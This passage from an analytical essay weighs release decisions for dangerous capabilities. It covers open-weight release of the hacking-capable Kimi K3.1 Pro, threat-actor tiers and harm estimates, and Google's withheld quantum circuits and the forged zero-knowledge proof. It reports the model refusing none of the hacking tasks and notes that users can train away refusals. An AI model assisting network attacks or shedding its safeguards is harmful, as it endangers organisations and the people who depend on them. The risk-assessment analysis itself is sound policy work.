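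Nobody can say how many attacks graded access has prevented, because nobody knows how many would have happened if Anthropic and OpenAI had released their models without restrictions. Graded access can't stop attackers who use downloadable models, which have no accounts to check. Constantin reports that when the Zero Energy results came out in December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

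## Models whose weights anyone can download

Graded access works through accounts, which a developer can refuse, monitor or close. Nobody needs an account to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The company announced the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* on 23 October 2026, offered it immediately through its own apps and API, and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company then posted them on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

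The intended users of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro include programmers, 3D designers and financial researchers, and it is a very good product for them. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But anyone who can download the files, or find somebody who has, can now use K3.1 Pro.

### Why the assessment has to come first

While K3.1 Pro ran only on Moonshot's computers, the company could block a customer, change a filter or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes what changes when a developer releases a model's weights, using five properties from Kapoor and colleagues (2024). Open weights reach more people, who can customise them more freely and run and adapt them on their own computers. The developer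 can't take the weights back, and it can't see or control what people do with them.

So evidence can easily arrive too late. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December, about five weeks after the weights went public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks, and the testers didn't have to trick or modify it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

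Anthropic could still tighten Mythos 5's safeguards after a worrying test, but Moonshot can do nothing about the copies people already have.

The assessment also has to cover what users could turn the model into, since they can train away its refusals, teach it new skills or connect it to other software. OpenAI considered this before it released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to Zhang, OpenAI examined how well the models resisted tampering and found that the larger one came within 1.2 percentage points of its best closed model on a test of practical biology. OpenAI concluded that the release could let people do more with biology.

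Downloading K3.1 Pro is much easier than running it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just holding them in memory would take 2.8 terabytes, or 35 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $1.4 million at Zhang's price of roughly $40,000 each. More compressed copies need less memory, but most people will still rent computers or use a copy that another company hosts. A host may check its customers or watch for misuse, but an attacker can choose one that does neither.

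### What Moonshot's cut achieved

Moonshot tried to limit the harm before release by removing hacking material, but not general programming, from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

To see what difference the cut in hacking skills made, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws.

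| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cut (not released) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The cut removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain presumably came from training in programming and in long, many-step tasks, which also improves hacking. K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, so it probably kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had.

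The cut looks more useful when Moonshot's model is compared with DeepSeek's. The uncut version would have scored 4.8 points above V4.1-Flash, and the released one scores 4.7 points below it. If this test is a fair measure, Moonshot achieved its stated aim of not giving attackers a better open model than they already had.

But an attacker can use both models. V4.1-Flash fails on 14.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro on 19%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.143 × 0.19, or 2.7%, of the tasks, so an attacker who tried one after the other would solve about 97%. The real figure must be lower, because both models tend to fail on the hard tasks. Still, a model that scores slightly worse than the best available one can increase the number of tasks an attacker can solve.

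Nobody seems to have published an attempt to restore what the cut removed. Further training could probably do it, since it worked cheaply for the filtered protein models described earlier, and much writing about computer attacks is public. Building good practice tasks would be harder, and the model's size would make training expensive. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious retraining of open models costs $1 million to $10 million. An attacker would be unlikely to pay that to recover 9.5 points when the released model already solves 81% of the tasks. But if one well-funded group retrained the model and shared it, everyone else could have it for free.

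### Describing attackers by six attributes

An assessor can describe the kinds of people who might misuse a model, even without being able to list everyone who might download it. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. A company called Magic gives one of the more exact descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major developers of open models, including DeepSeek, have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their users.

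Zhang's scheme describes a threat actor by six attributes, each divided into tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Complete mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more |
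| Infrastructure | What the public can buy or download | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the other five lines has five, which allows 12,500 combinations. The purpose is to make an assessor fill in all six lines, because a group that is weak on one line may be strong on another.

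Past cases support some of the boundaries. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money. The time tiers have weaker support because they are based on how long terrorists spent planning attacks but, for hacking, on how long intruders stayed in a network before someone noticed them. Zhang acknowledges this difference.

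Zhang applies the scheme to two imaginary threats, a radicalised microbiologist and a small criminal gang.

| Attribute | Lone researcher | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Can run a model independently | Can build tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | Graduate training | Knows the concepts, follows instructions |
| Organisation | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
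| Infrastructure | A shared university laboratory | Its own dedicated systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | A day to a week |

The researcher already knows the science and mostly needs help with planning and practical problems. Zhang therefore suggests testing a model on long planning tasks with people who have doctorates. The gang needs facts about its targets and about particular methods of attack, so a better test would give small teams several sessions to research a target. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide this difference.

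K3.1 Pro also helps them to different degrees. At $42 per success, $50,000 would pay for about 1,200 successful attacks on networks like the institute's, so the gang would probably run out of time before money. The researcher could never afford to run the whole model and would depend on a copy hosted by someone else. Open release mainly gives the researcher a choice of hosts, some of which may not notice or care about alarming questions.

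Zhang's tiers don't always match the descriptions. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest technical tier, but places the researcher in the second. Zhang also says the gang rents its infrastructure, which belongs one tier below the "dedicated" systems in its profile. If Zhang finds it hard to place two invented actors, two companies could easily place the same real group differently, though writing the tiers down at least lets others spot the disagreement.

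The scheme describes what each actor can do, but not how many such actors there are or how many would try to cause harm. An assessor needs those figures to estimate the effect of a release.

### Adding up the harm

The sum over burglars in the meter example assumed that the model changed only their success rates. An AI model may also encourage new people to try, or make each success more damaging, so an assessor has to compare all three numbers for each tier of attacker:

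added harm = sum over tiers of (attempts × success rate × damage with the model − attempts × success rate × damage without it)

Here is an example for one year, with invented figures in which the damage per success stays the same.

| Attackers | Attempts, without → with | Success rate, without → with | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100,000 → 150,000 | 1% → 2% | $20,000 | $40 million |
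| Middling | 1,000 → 1,000 | 10% → 12% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Strong | 10 → 10 | 40% → 50% | $10 million | $10 million |

Weak attackers cause two-thirds of the $60 million in added harm. They succeed 3,000 times instead of 1,000, and no single success is a disaster. Simple measures such as software updates and better login methods would prevent much of this harm.

Strong attackers might attack a power grid instead of a company, which could raise the damage from each success from $10 million to $200 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, they would still succeed five times a year instead of four, but the extra success would add $200 million in harm. Total added harm would rise to $250 million, 80% of it from strong attackers. Keeping the model away from amateurs would then do little good, and the assessor should worry most about a handful of groups that are very good at getting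 around restrictions.

The figure that reversed the result is one of the hardest to estimate, because attacks of that size are rare. An assessor should therefore publish the figures for each tier and show how much each would have to change before a different tier dominated.

### A published calculation

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of calculation for hacking, dividing attackers into five tiers. It estimates that public API access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. The two weakest tiers, which include phishing and common malware, account for $49.65 billion (73%) of this. The middle tier adds $18 billion, and the two strongest together add only about $0.25 billion.

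They then multiply the harm by a factor for each form of release. For open weights the factor is 2, which gives $135.8 billion. If only vetted customers had access, the total would be $0.32 billion.

These figures are much less precise than they look. The starting point, $500 billion of cybercrime a year without AI, comes from a published estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The middle tier's success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six out of ten attempts. The researchers acknowledge that nearly everything else is their own judgement. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to the total, and they call the dominance of weak attackers "a modelling choice".

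The factor of 2 for open weights is also a guess. It's the same for every tier, which seems unlikely to be right, because a beginner who can't run a huge model gains little from downloading it, while a skilled group can use it in secret and retrain it freely.

The calculation also leaves out something that could be large. For one type of phishing, the researchers assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed, with $10,000 of damage each. They assume AI adds another 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed:

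16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This figure counts only the extra attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion.

The researchers also count no benefit to defenders, which raises their estimate. They show that if defensive AI prevented 75% of the weak tiers' added harm, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Their firmest conclusion is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, which holds across the whole range for the starting figure. They take the $1 billion threshold from a California law about single catastrophic incidents, but their total consists mostly of small crimes, so exceeding the threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

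### Judging a release against what is already available

The $67.9 billion is the amount Mythos Preview adds compared with a world without AI. By the same method, older models that never completed the simulated attack add about $49.9 billion, because the researchers keep the figures for the weak tiers the same whichever model they assess. Mythos Preview adds only $18 billion compared with those models, and $12 billion if a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is already available.

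The marginal-risk argument, which Zhang traces to Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper, supports using the later comparisons. They defined marginal risk as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. This is the same idea as capability uplift, applied to a release decision. It is a good argument because, if attackers can already download V4.1-Flash, withholding a similar model deprives honest users of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers.

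But the baseline must include only tools the attacker can use. Safeguards and vetting keep most criminals from using the full abilities of the best closed models, so it is not very reassuring that K3.1 Pro is still behind those models, as Moonshot points out. For an attacker who would never have got access to Mythos 5, an open model of similar ability could be a large gain.

A more serious problem is that many small increases can add up to a large one. A rule might allow any open release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than five percentage points over the best existing open model. Ten releases could then raise the rate from 30% to 80% without any developer breaking the rule or anyone deciding whether a 50-point rise was acceptable.

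Open models have improved quickly. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in a test, GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June 2026, reached step 11 of an attack on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the testers judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in. By December, K3.1 Pro performed like Mythos 5 on better-defended networks. These improvements were larger than my imaginary rule would allow, but each new model still makes the next one seem less remarkable.

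Developers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. Suppose the best open model solves 33% of an attacker's tasks, and two companies are each about to release a new open model that solves 80%. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, because the other company's model will be just as good, but together the two releases raise the attacker's success rate by 47 percentage points.

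One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, which is based on how much a model helps a beginner compared with "tools available in 2021". Under that threshold, a developer can't justify a release by showing that its model adds little to one released last month. But almost any good model now exceeds what was available in 2021, so a company that held its model back for that reason might prevent no harm.

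Developers should therefore report both figures. The increase over today's tools better predicts what one company's decision will change. Governments and defenders can use the increase since a fixed date to judge how much protection they now need and whether to seek a limit that applies to every developer. No single company can stop this second figure from growing, so it is of little use unless someone with wider authority acts on it.

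### What openness gives honest users

The calculations above leave out the benefits of open weights. AISI lists private hosting, adapting a model to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. For example, a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company could run a model on its own computers. Zhang adds that open release spreads power more widely, since fewer people depend on a few companies.

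Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This matters most for people excluded by graded access, such as a lone security researcher who can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier. Honest users also benefit because nobody can withdraw the weights. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every customer lost them at once, which couldn't happen to a company running its own copy of K3.1 Pro.

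It is hard to say whether these defensive benefits outweigh the harm. In my first invented example, attackers with the model do $170 million of damage a year, $60 million more than without it. Defenders using the same model would have to prevent about 35% of the $170 million to offset that increase. That may be possible for common crimes, which good automatic defences can stop in large numbers. It seems much harder against skilled groups, who need to find only one weakness while the defender has to protect everything. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

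A developer that intends to publish its weights can still choose when to do so. Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot waited only 12 days after launching K3.1 Pro on its own services. If it had waited five more weeks, it would have had the British results before making a decision it couldn't reverse. Most users could have kept using the API while those who needed their own copy waited.

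## Google's unpublished quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve encryption

In March 2026, a team at Google published part of a mathematical result that showed how to break elliptic-curve encryption on a quantum computer with fewer computing resources than earlier methods. The team tried to release what defenders needed and withhold what attackers needed, whereas Moonshot had to either release its model's weights or keep them. The Logjam researchers had recommended elliptic curves as a replacement for weak Diffie-Hellman primes. Elliptic curves now help protect web traffic, electronic passports and software updates, and most cryptocurrencies depend on them.

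### How Shor's algorithm finds a private key

A Bitcoin owner's private key is a 256-bit whole number, k. The matching public key is a point, Q, on a curve called secp256k1. A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third, and Q is the sum of k copies of a standard point, P. Computing Q from k is quick, but computing k from Q would take ordinary computers far longer than the age of the universe. Anyone who managed it could sign payments as the owner.

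In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to work back with a quantum computer. Such a machine stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. A row of qubits can therefore hold a superposition of all the numbers in a range. Shor's algorithm sets up two rows, u and v, and computes the point

u × P + v × Q = (u + k × v) × P

The two sides are equal because Q is k × P. Raising u by k and lowering v by 1 leaves the result unchanged. If k were 3, for example, u = 1 and v = 2 would give 7 × P, and so would u = 4 and v = 1. The pairs that give the same point form a regular pattern that depends on k. Reading the qubits at this stage would give only one random pair, so the algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels out most answers that don't fit the pattern. An ordinary computer can then calculate k from the numbers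 that remain.

Nearly all the work consists of adding points. Google's team handles u and v in 16-bit chunks, which requires 32 additions, and known shortcuts reduce that to 28. The team's product was a better circuit for performing one of these additions. A quantum circuit is a list of elementary operations, called *gates*, that the machine applies to its qubits in order.

### The March 2026 estimates

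*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports the computing resources needed for the whole attack with each of two versions of the circuit.

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 1,450 |
| Toffoli gates | at most 90 million | at most 70 million |
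| Running time | about 23 minutes | about 18 minutes |

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware that makes frequent errors. A *logical qubit* is a group of hundreds of physical qubits that together behave like one reliable qubit. A *Toffoli gate* flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates take a lot of resources to carry out reliably, so their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

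The totals follow from the cost of one addition. In the version with fewer qubits, each addition takes at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and looking up the points for each chunk takes another 0.2 million:

28 × (2.7 million + 0.2 million) ≈ 81 million

The team estimated that either version would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the 9 million in an earlier estimate. The new circuits account for only part of this reduction, because the earlier estimate was for a different kind of hardware and the team also used a denser way of storing logical qubits, already described in other papers. The circuits need roughly half as many logical qubits as the earlier method and less than half as many Toffoli gates.

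A machine could do half the calculation before the target's public key was known, leaving about nine minutes' work for the faster version. Many Bitcoin owners reveal their public key only when they spend, and the payment then waits an average of ten minutes for confirmation. If confirmations arrive at random at that rate, the chance of waiting more than nine minutes is e^(−0.9), or about 41%, which would give a thief with such a machine time to work out the key before the payment was confirmed.

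### Uplift for a machine that nobody has

Nobody could use the circuits in March 2026, because no quantum computer came close to running them. Craig Gidney, who designed the circuits, puts the chance of a capable machine within years at between 10% and 50% in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). On the same blog, he notes that current machines make about one error per thousand gates, while a real attack needs billions of gates. Error correction is still being developed.

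The uplift was therefore zero at the time, just as a poison design gives no uplift to somebody who can't make the poison. But the circuits could bring forward the date when a quantum computer became dangerous. If the largest quantum computer doubled in size every year (an invented rate), halving the size an attacker needs would bring that date forward by one year, and cutting it to a twentieth would bring it forward by a little over four. An assessor can therefore measure this kind of uplift in years.

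The first to gain would be the owners of a quantum computer able to run the circuits, probably a government or a large company. They could also afford to hire experts to design their own circuit, so reading Google's would help them less than it first appears.

### Separating the cost from the circuit

Banks, browser makers and cryptocurrency developers have to decide how soon to switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, meaning encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. To plan the switch, they need to know how large a quantum computer would have to be to threaten them. An attacker with such a computer would need the circuit itself, but defenders don't, because their replacement is the same whichever circuit the attacker uses.

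The division isn't perfect. A hostile government can also learn from a low cost estimate that building the machine would be cheaper than it thought. Researchers who want to check or improve the attack need the circuit even though they don't want to steal anything.

Google's researchers had previously published their methods for attacking RSA in full. Gidney planned to do the same here, but others objected that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not switch from elliptic-curve encryption in time. As a compromise, Google published only the circuits' resource requirements. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the company's account of the decision, Babbush and Neven (2026) say Google consulted the US government first, and they urge other teams to follow its example.

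Publishing only the figures, without evidence, would have caused a different problem. A cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it, so a false report that thieves will soon be able to break it could do real damage. Google therefore needed to show that its estimate was sound without revealing the circuit.

### How the zero-knowledge proof worked

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. Someone runs a public program that adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but it does not reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

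Google's secret input was the circuit, and its public program was a tester that worked as follows.

1. The program computes a fingerprint of the circuit, which would change if anyone altered the circuit. Google published the fingerprint, so it could not later substitute another circuit.
2. The program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random-looking additions as tests. Google could not simply choose easy ones, because any change to the circuit changes the tests.
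3. The program runs the circuit on each test and checks the answer. An ordinary computer can do this, because the circuit performs ordinary arithmetic on each number in the superposition, and the tester tries one number at a time.
4. The program counts the qubits and Toffoli gates and stops with an error if either exceeds the stated limit.
5. Separate software records every step of the run and condenses the record into a short proof that the tester finished without an error. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

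A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would almost certainly fail. Its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99^9,024 ≈ 1 in 2^130

A dishonest team could get new tests by making trivial changes to a bad circuit, but no computer could make 2^130 attempts. The team could get a circuit through if it was wrong on one input in a thousand, since such a circuit would pass about once in 8,300 attempts. But Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors. Even if each of the 28 additions independently went wrong 1% of the time, about 75% of runs would contain no error, and an attacker could try again after a failed run.

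The proof covers only the addition. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, advice from the consultancy Symbolic Software to its clients, points out that the resources estimated for the whole attack still depend on standard methods outside the proof. The number of physical qubits also depends on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. The firm still told its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, because switching too early wastes some money but waiting too long could expose secrets permanently.

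Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

### The forged proof

Trail of Bits forged a proof within two weeks, without a quantum computer. The proof passed Google's original checks and appeared to describe a much better circuit.

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
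| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The firm had found flaws in Google's tester, not a better circuit. One flaw let a circuit use Toffoli gates without the tester counting them, and the forged circuit actually used almost 6 million. Another let the circuit erase qubits in a way that no quantum circuit can. The proof still correctly showed that the tester had run to the end, but the tester did not check what it was supposed to.

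Trail of Bits could have claimed any Toffoli count. A count of zero would have made any expert suspicious, but a believable improvement of 10% would have been much harder to recognize as false, so someone hoping to frighten Bitcoin's owners might have preferred to claim that.

Google repaired the software, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on 15 April. The circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits agreed that the scientific claim was unaffected. The firm argued more broadly that a proof of this kind requires people to trust programmers and their tools instead of scientific experts. It found the flaws only because Google had published the tester and clear instructions for using it.

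### The French reconstruction

In early June, about two months after Google's announcement, a researcher at the French institute Inria published circuits of nearly the same size. Schrottenloher (2026) described the method in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* and released the code.

| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
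| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher used about 1.5% more qubits than Google and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates. His main improvement was to division, the hardest part of adding two points. The usual method, which goes back to Euclid, takes hundreds of small steps. An ordinary computer can discard its intermediate results, but a quantum computer has to keep them or undo them. His circuit first runs Euclid's method on two numbers and keeps a compact record of each step. It then replays the record on a second pair of numbers, so it never has to store all four at once.

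He took this idea from a published paper on another subject. Gidney confirmed that his team had written that paper a few months before the announcement, and that Google's secret circuits used the same key ideas. The team had known that anyone who read its earlier work closely could figure out the secret, and had not expected the secret to last the year.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to improve the addition circuit. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. By 26 July the best entry scored 1.50 billion, about half the 2.99 billion scored by Google's lower-gate version.

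That comparison favours the contest, because its rules fixed one of the two points in advance, while a real attack has to select it from a superposition. The organisers and participants also built a version without this simplification, which needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million Toffoli gates and scores 1.96 billion, about a third below Google's score. They stress that none of this is a working attack. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote the contest paper, had also co-written Google's.

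### Would somebody else have found it anyway?

People who argue that withholding a result is useless because someone else will find it often conflate three claims: that rediscovery is likely, that it will happen soon, and that it makes withholding pointless. Gidney's account includes enough dates to test each claim in this case.

Others were very likely to rediscover the circuits, which used the same building blocks as many other quantum algorithms, so work on one algorithm was bound to turn up better methods for another. Gidney compares secrets to lies, because keeping one means having to keep others. To protect the circuits, Google would also have had to withhold its paper on the other algorithm, and perhaps any work that followed from that paper.

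It is less clear whether rediscovery had to come soon. Gidney's discovery stayed secret for about ten months before the announcement but only two months after it, when Schrottenloher's paper appeared. Gidney thinks the announcement helped by drawing attention to a tiny field and showing researchers that a solution existed, so they didn't have to wonder whether the search was worthwhile. The published counts also gave them a target. Scott Aaronson had predicted this in April, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. A reader of his blog recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on ordinary encryption without the details, and someone else reconstructed it within a week.

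But the announcement may explain only part of the difference, since Google's revealing paper on the other algorithm came out only during those ten months. Chinese researchers also published a related method within days of Google's announcement, so researchers outside Google were already working on similar methods.

Secrets can last much longer when nobody announces anything. Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, gives two examples. In 1973, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised what became RSA. Academics reinvented it within a few years, but GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Outsiders did not find it until the late 1980s. Known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because there may be older secrets that nobody has rediscovered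 and that therefore can't be counted.

### What a two-month delay is worth

Even if others are certain to rediscover a result quickly, a delay can be valuable if defenders use it, as DNA suppliers did in the ten months before the flaw in their screening became public. Each month of that delay mattered because attackers could have exploited the flaw immediately.

Replacing elliptic curves takes much longer. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), to move sensitive federal systems to post-quantum methods. According to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026), the deadlines are the end of 2030 for agreeing on secret keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. Google's announcement came 69 months before the second deadline. If agencies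 spread the work evenly over those 69 months, they would finish about 3% of it in two months.

The two months were worth even less than this suggests, because no attacker had a machine that could run the circuit. Withholding a circuit prevents attacks only once an attacker has such a machine, and only until the attacker gets the circuit some other way or the target becomes safe. If a suitable machine appears in January 2030 and a company finishes its upgrade in January 2032, withholding the circuit can protect that company for at most those two years.

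| Circuit stays secret until | Period of attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | none |
| January 2030 | none |
| January 2031 | one year |
| January 2032 or later | two years |

In this example, keeping the circuit secret for nearly four years would prevent no attacks, and each month of secrecy after that would prevent a month of attacks. Withholding the circuit could therefore have helped in principle, but only if Google kept it secret for years, and the circuit's designer didn't expect it to stay secret that long.

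Some targets can never be made safe, so keeping the circuits secret could only postpone attacks on them. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are locked by an old type of script that exposes the public key, and many of their owners probably can't move them to a safer one because they have lost their private keys. Traffic that has already been recorded can't be re-encrypted either.

Gidney concluded that "We should just publish openly", because the proofs had brought little benefit and many drawbacks. A zero-knowledge proof hides the method but reveals exactly who knows it, so criminals and governments might use force to get it. This risk could become serious once capable quantum computers exist.

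Ivezic expects companies and governments to draw the opposite lesson and announce nothing at all. Researchers with later findings, such as those withheld in December 2026, could also stay silent. Silence would probably have kept Google's circuits secret for longer, but defenders would have gone on planning around the old estimate of 9 million physical qubits. If machines doubled in size every year, as in the earlier example, those defenders would have believed they had four more years than they did. That seems much more dangerous than giving a future attacker a circuit that other experts could design.

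On the day of Google's announcement, a company called Oratomic published full estimates for a different kind of quantum computer. It argued that withholding them would slow the whole field and leave people to speculate.

### What secrecy cost other researchers

Between March and June, other researchers could confirm that Google's circuit existed but could not look for mistakes in its design or build on it. Symbolic Software said this reduced them from auditors to verifiers. It worried less about Google than about less careful teams that might later ask for the same trust. Because of the secrecy, Schrottenloher also had to spend time reconstructing something that already existed, although he improved it.

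Cryptographers had given Aaronson similar advice. He had compared Google's decision with that of the physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction needed and did not publish the result. The cryptographers he most respected told him that their field had decades of experience with this question, and that "the answer is that you publish".

The contest shows that people work faster when they share a method, which would help attackers too. Early entries used about 2,000 qubits. Participants then adopted the record-and-replay method that Schrottenloher had adapted for this problem, and the number fell to 1,168. A separate group of entries reduced it to 825 by 26 July and later to 813. However, the 825-qubit circuit needs about 489 million Toffoli gates for each addition, which would make an attack extremely slow. The results showed defenders that Google's figure of 1,200 logical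 qubits was not a minimum, so upgrade plans should not treat it as one.

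## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI in 2026: what was published and what was withheld

In March 2026, Google announced an attack on elliptic curves, publishing the resources it requires but keeping the method secret. An unreleased Claude model later found an attack on the new encryption meant to replace elliptic curves, and Anthropic published it in full on 30 November. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had also found weaknesses in encryption people already use, but did not say which kinds. The November and December discoveries are unrelated, although many people confused them at the time.

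### Secrets hidden in noisy equations

The published attack concerns *lattice cryptography*, the basis of the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position. The same puzzle is easier to picture as a set of slightly wrong equations. Suppose Alice's secret is x = 4 and y = 1, and she publishes

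3x + 5y ≈ 18

7x + 2y ≈ 29

The true totals are 17 and 30, so each published total is off by one. An eavesdropper can treat the equations as exact, get 3.76 and 1.34, and round to 4 and 1. Real systems have hundreds of unknowns and, like Diffie-Hellman, keep only remainders, so the small errors make this method give the wrong answer.

In an *unstructured* lattice all the coefficients are random, so 256 equations in 256 unknowns require 65,536 random numbers. A *structured* lattice requires only 256, because each row is derived from the one above. The last number moves to the front with its sign changed, and the others shift one place to the right, so (2, 7, 1, 5) becomes (−5, 2, 7, 1). This makes keys much smaller, and the standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use structured lattices. But the pattern may also help an attacker, and the Claude model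 found a way to exploit it.

### Why the new attack is slower on real keys

The attack needs a quantum computer and runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, a term that describes how the work grows with the size of the puzzle, n. If n doubles from 256 to 512, a polynomial such as n³ grows by a factor of 8, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) by about 131,000 (from 2^64 to 2^81), and the exponential 2^n by 2^256. Quasi-polynomial growth is much closer to the polynomial, whereas designers of encryption had hoped for growth close to the exponential.

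A growth rate alone doesn't determine how much work it takes to break a particular key. Suppose an older attack takes 2^(n ÷ 2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, but they show how an attack whose step count grows more slowly can still take more steps at every size anyone uses.

| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
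| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256 at every security level. Their higher levels use more structured blocks instead of a larger n, and the exponent in the new attack's running time grows with the number of blocks, k. If the exponent were proportional to k² (again an invented rule), going from two blocks to four would increase the running time from 2^1,280 steps to 2^5,120.

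*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), puts the number of quantum operations the new attack needs far above 2^1,000, a 302-digit number, for even the smallest versions of the standards. By comparison, Google's circuits for breaking elliptic curves need at most 90 million of their most resource-intensive operation. The group calls the new attack "galactic" and notes that even the best older attacks, which need much less computation, are far out of reach.

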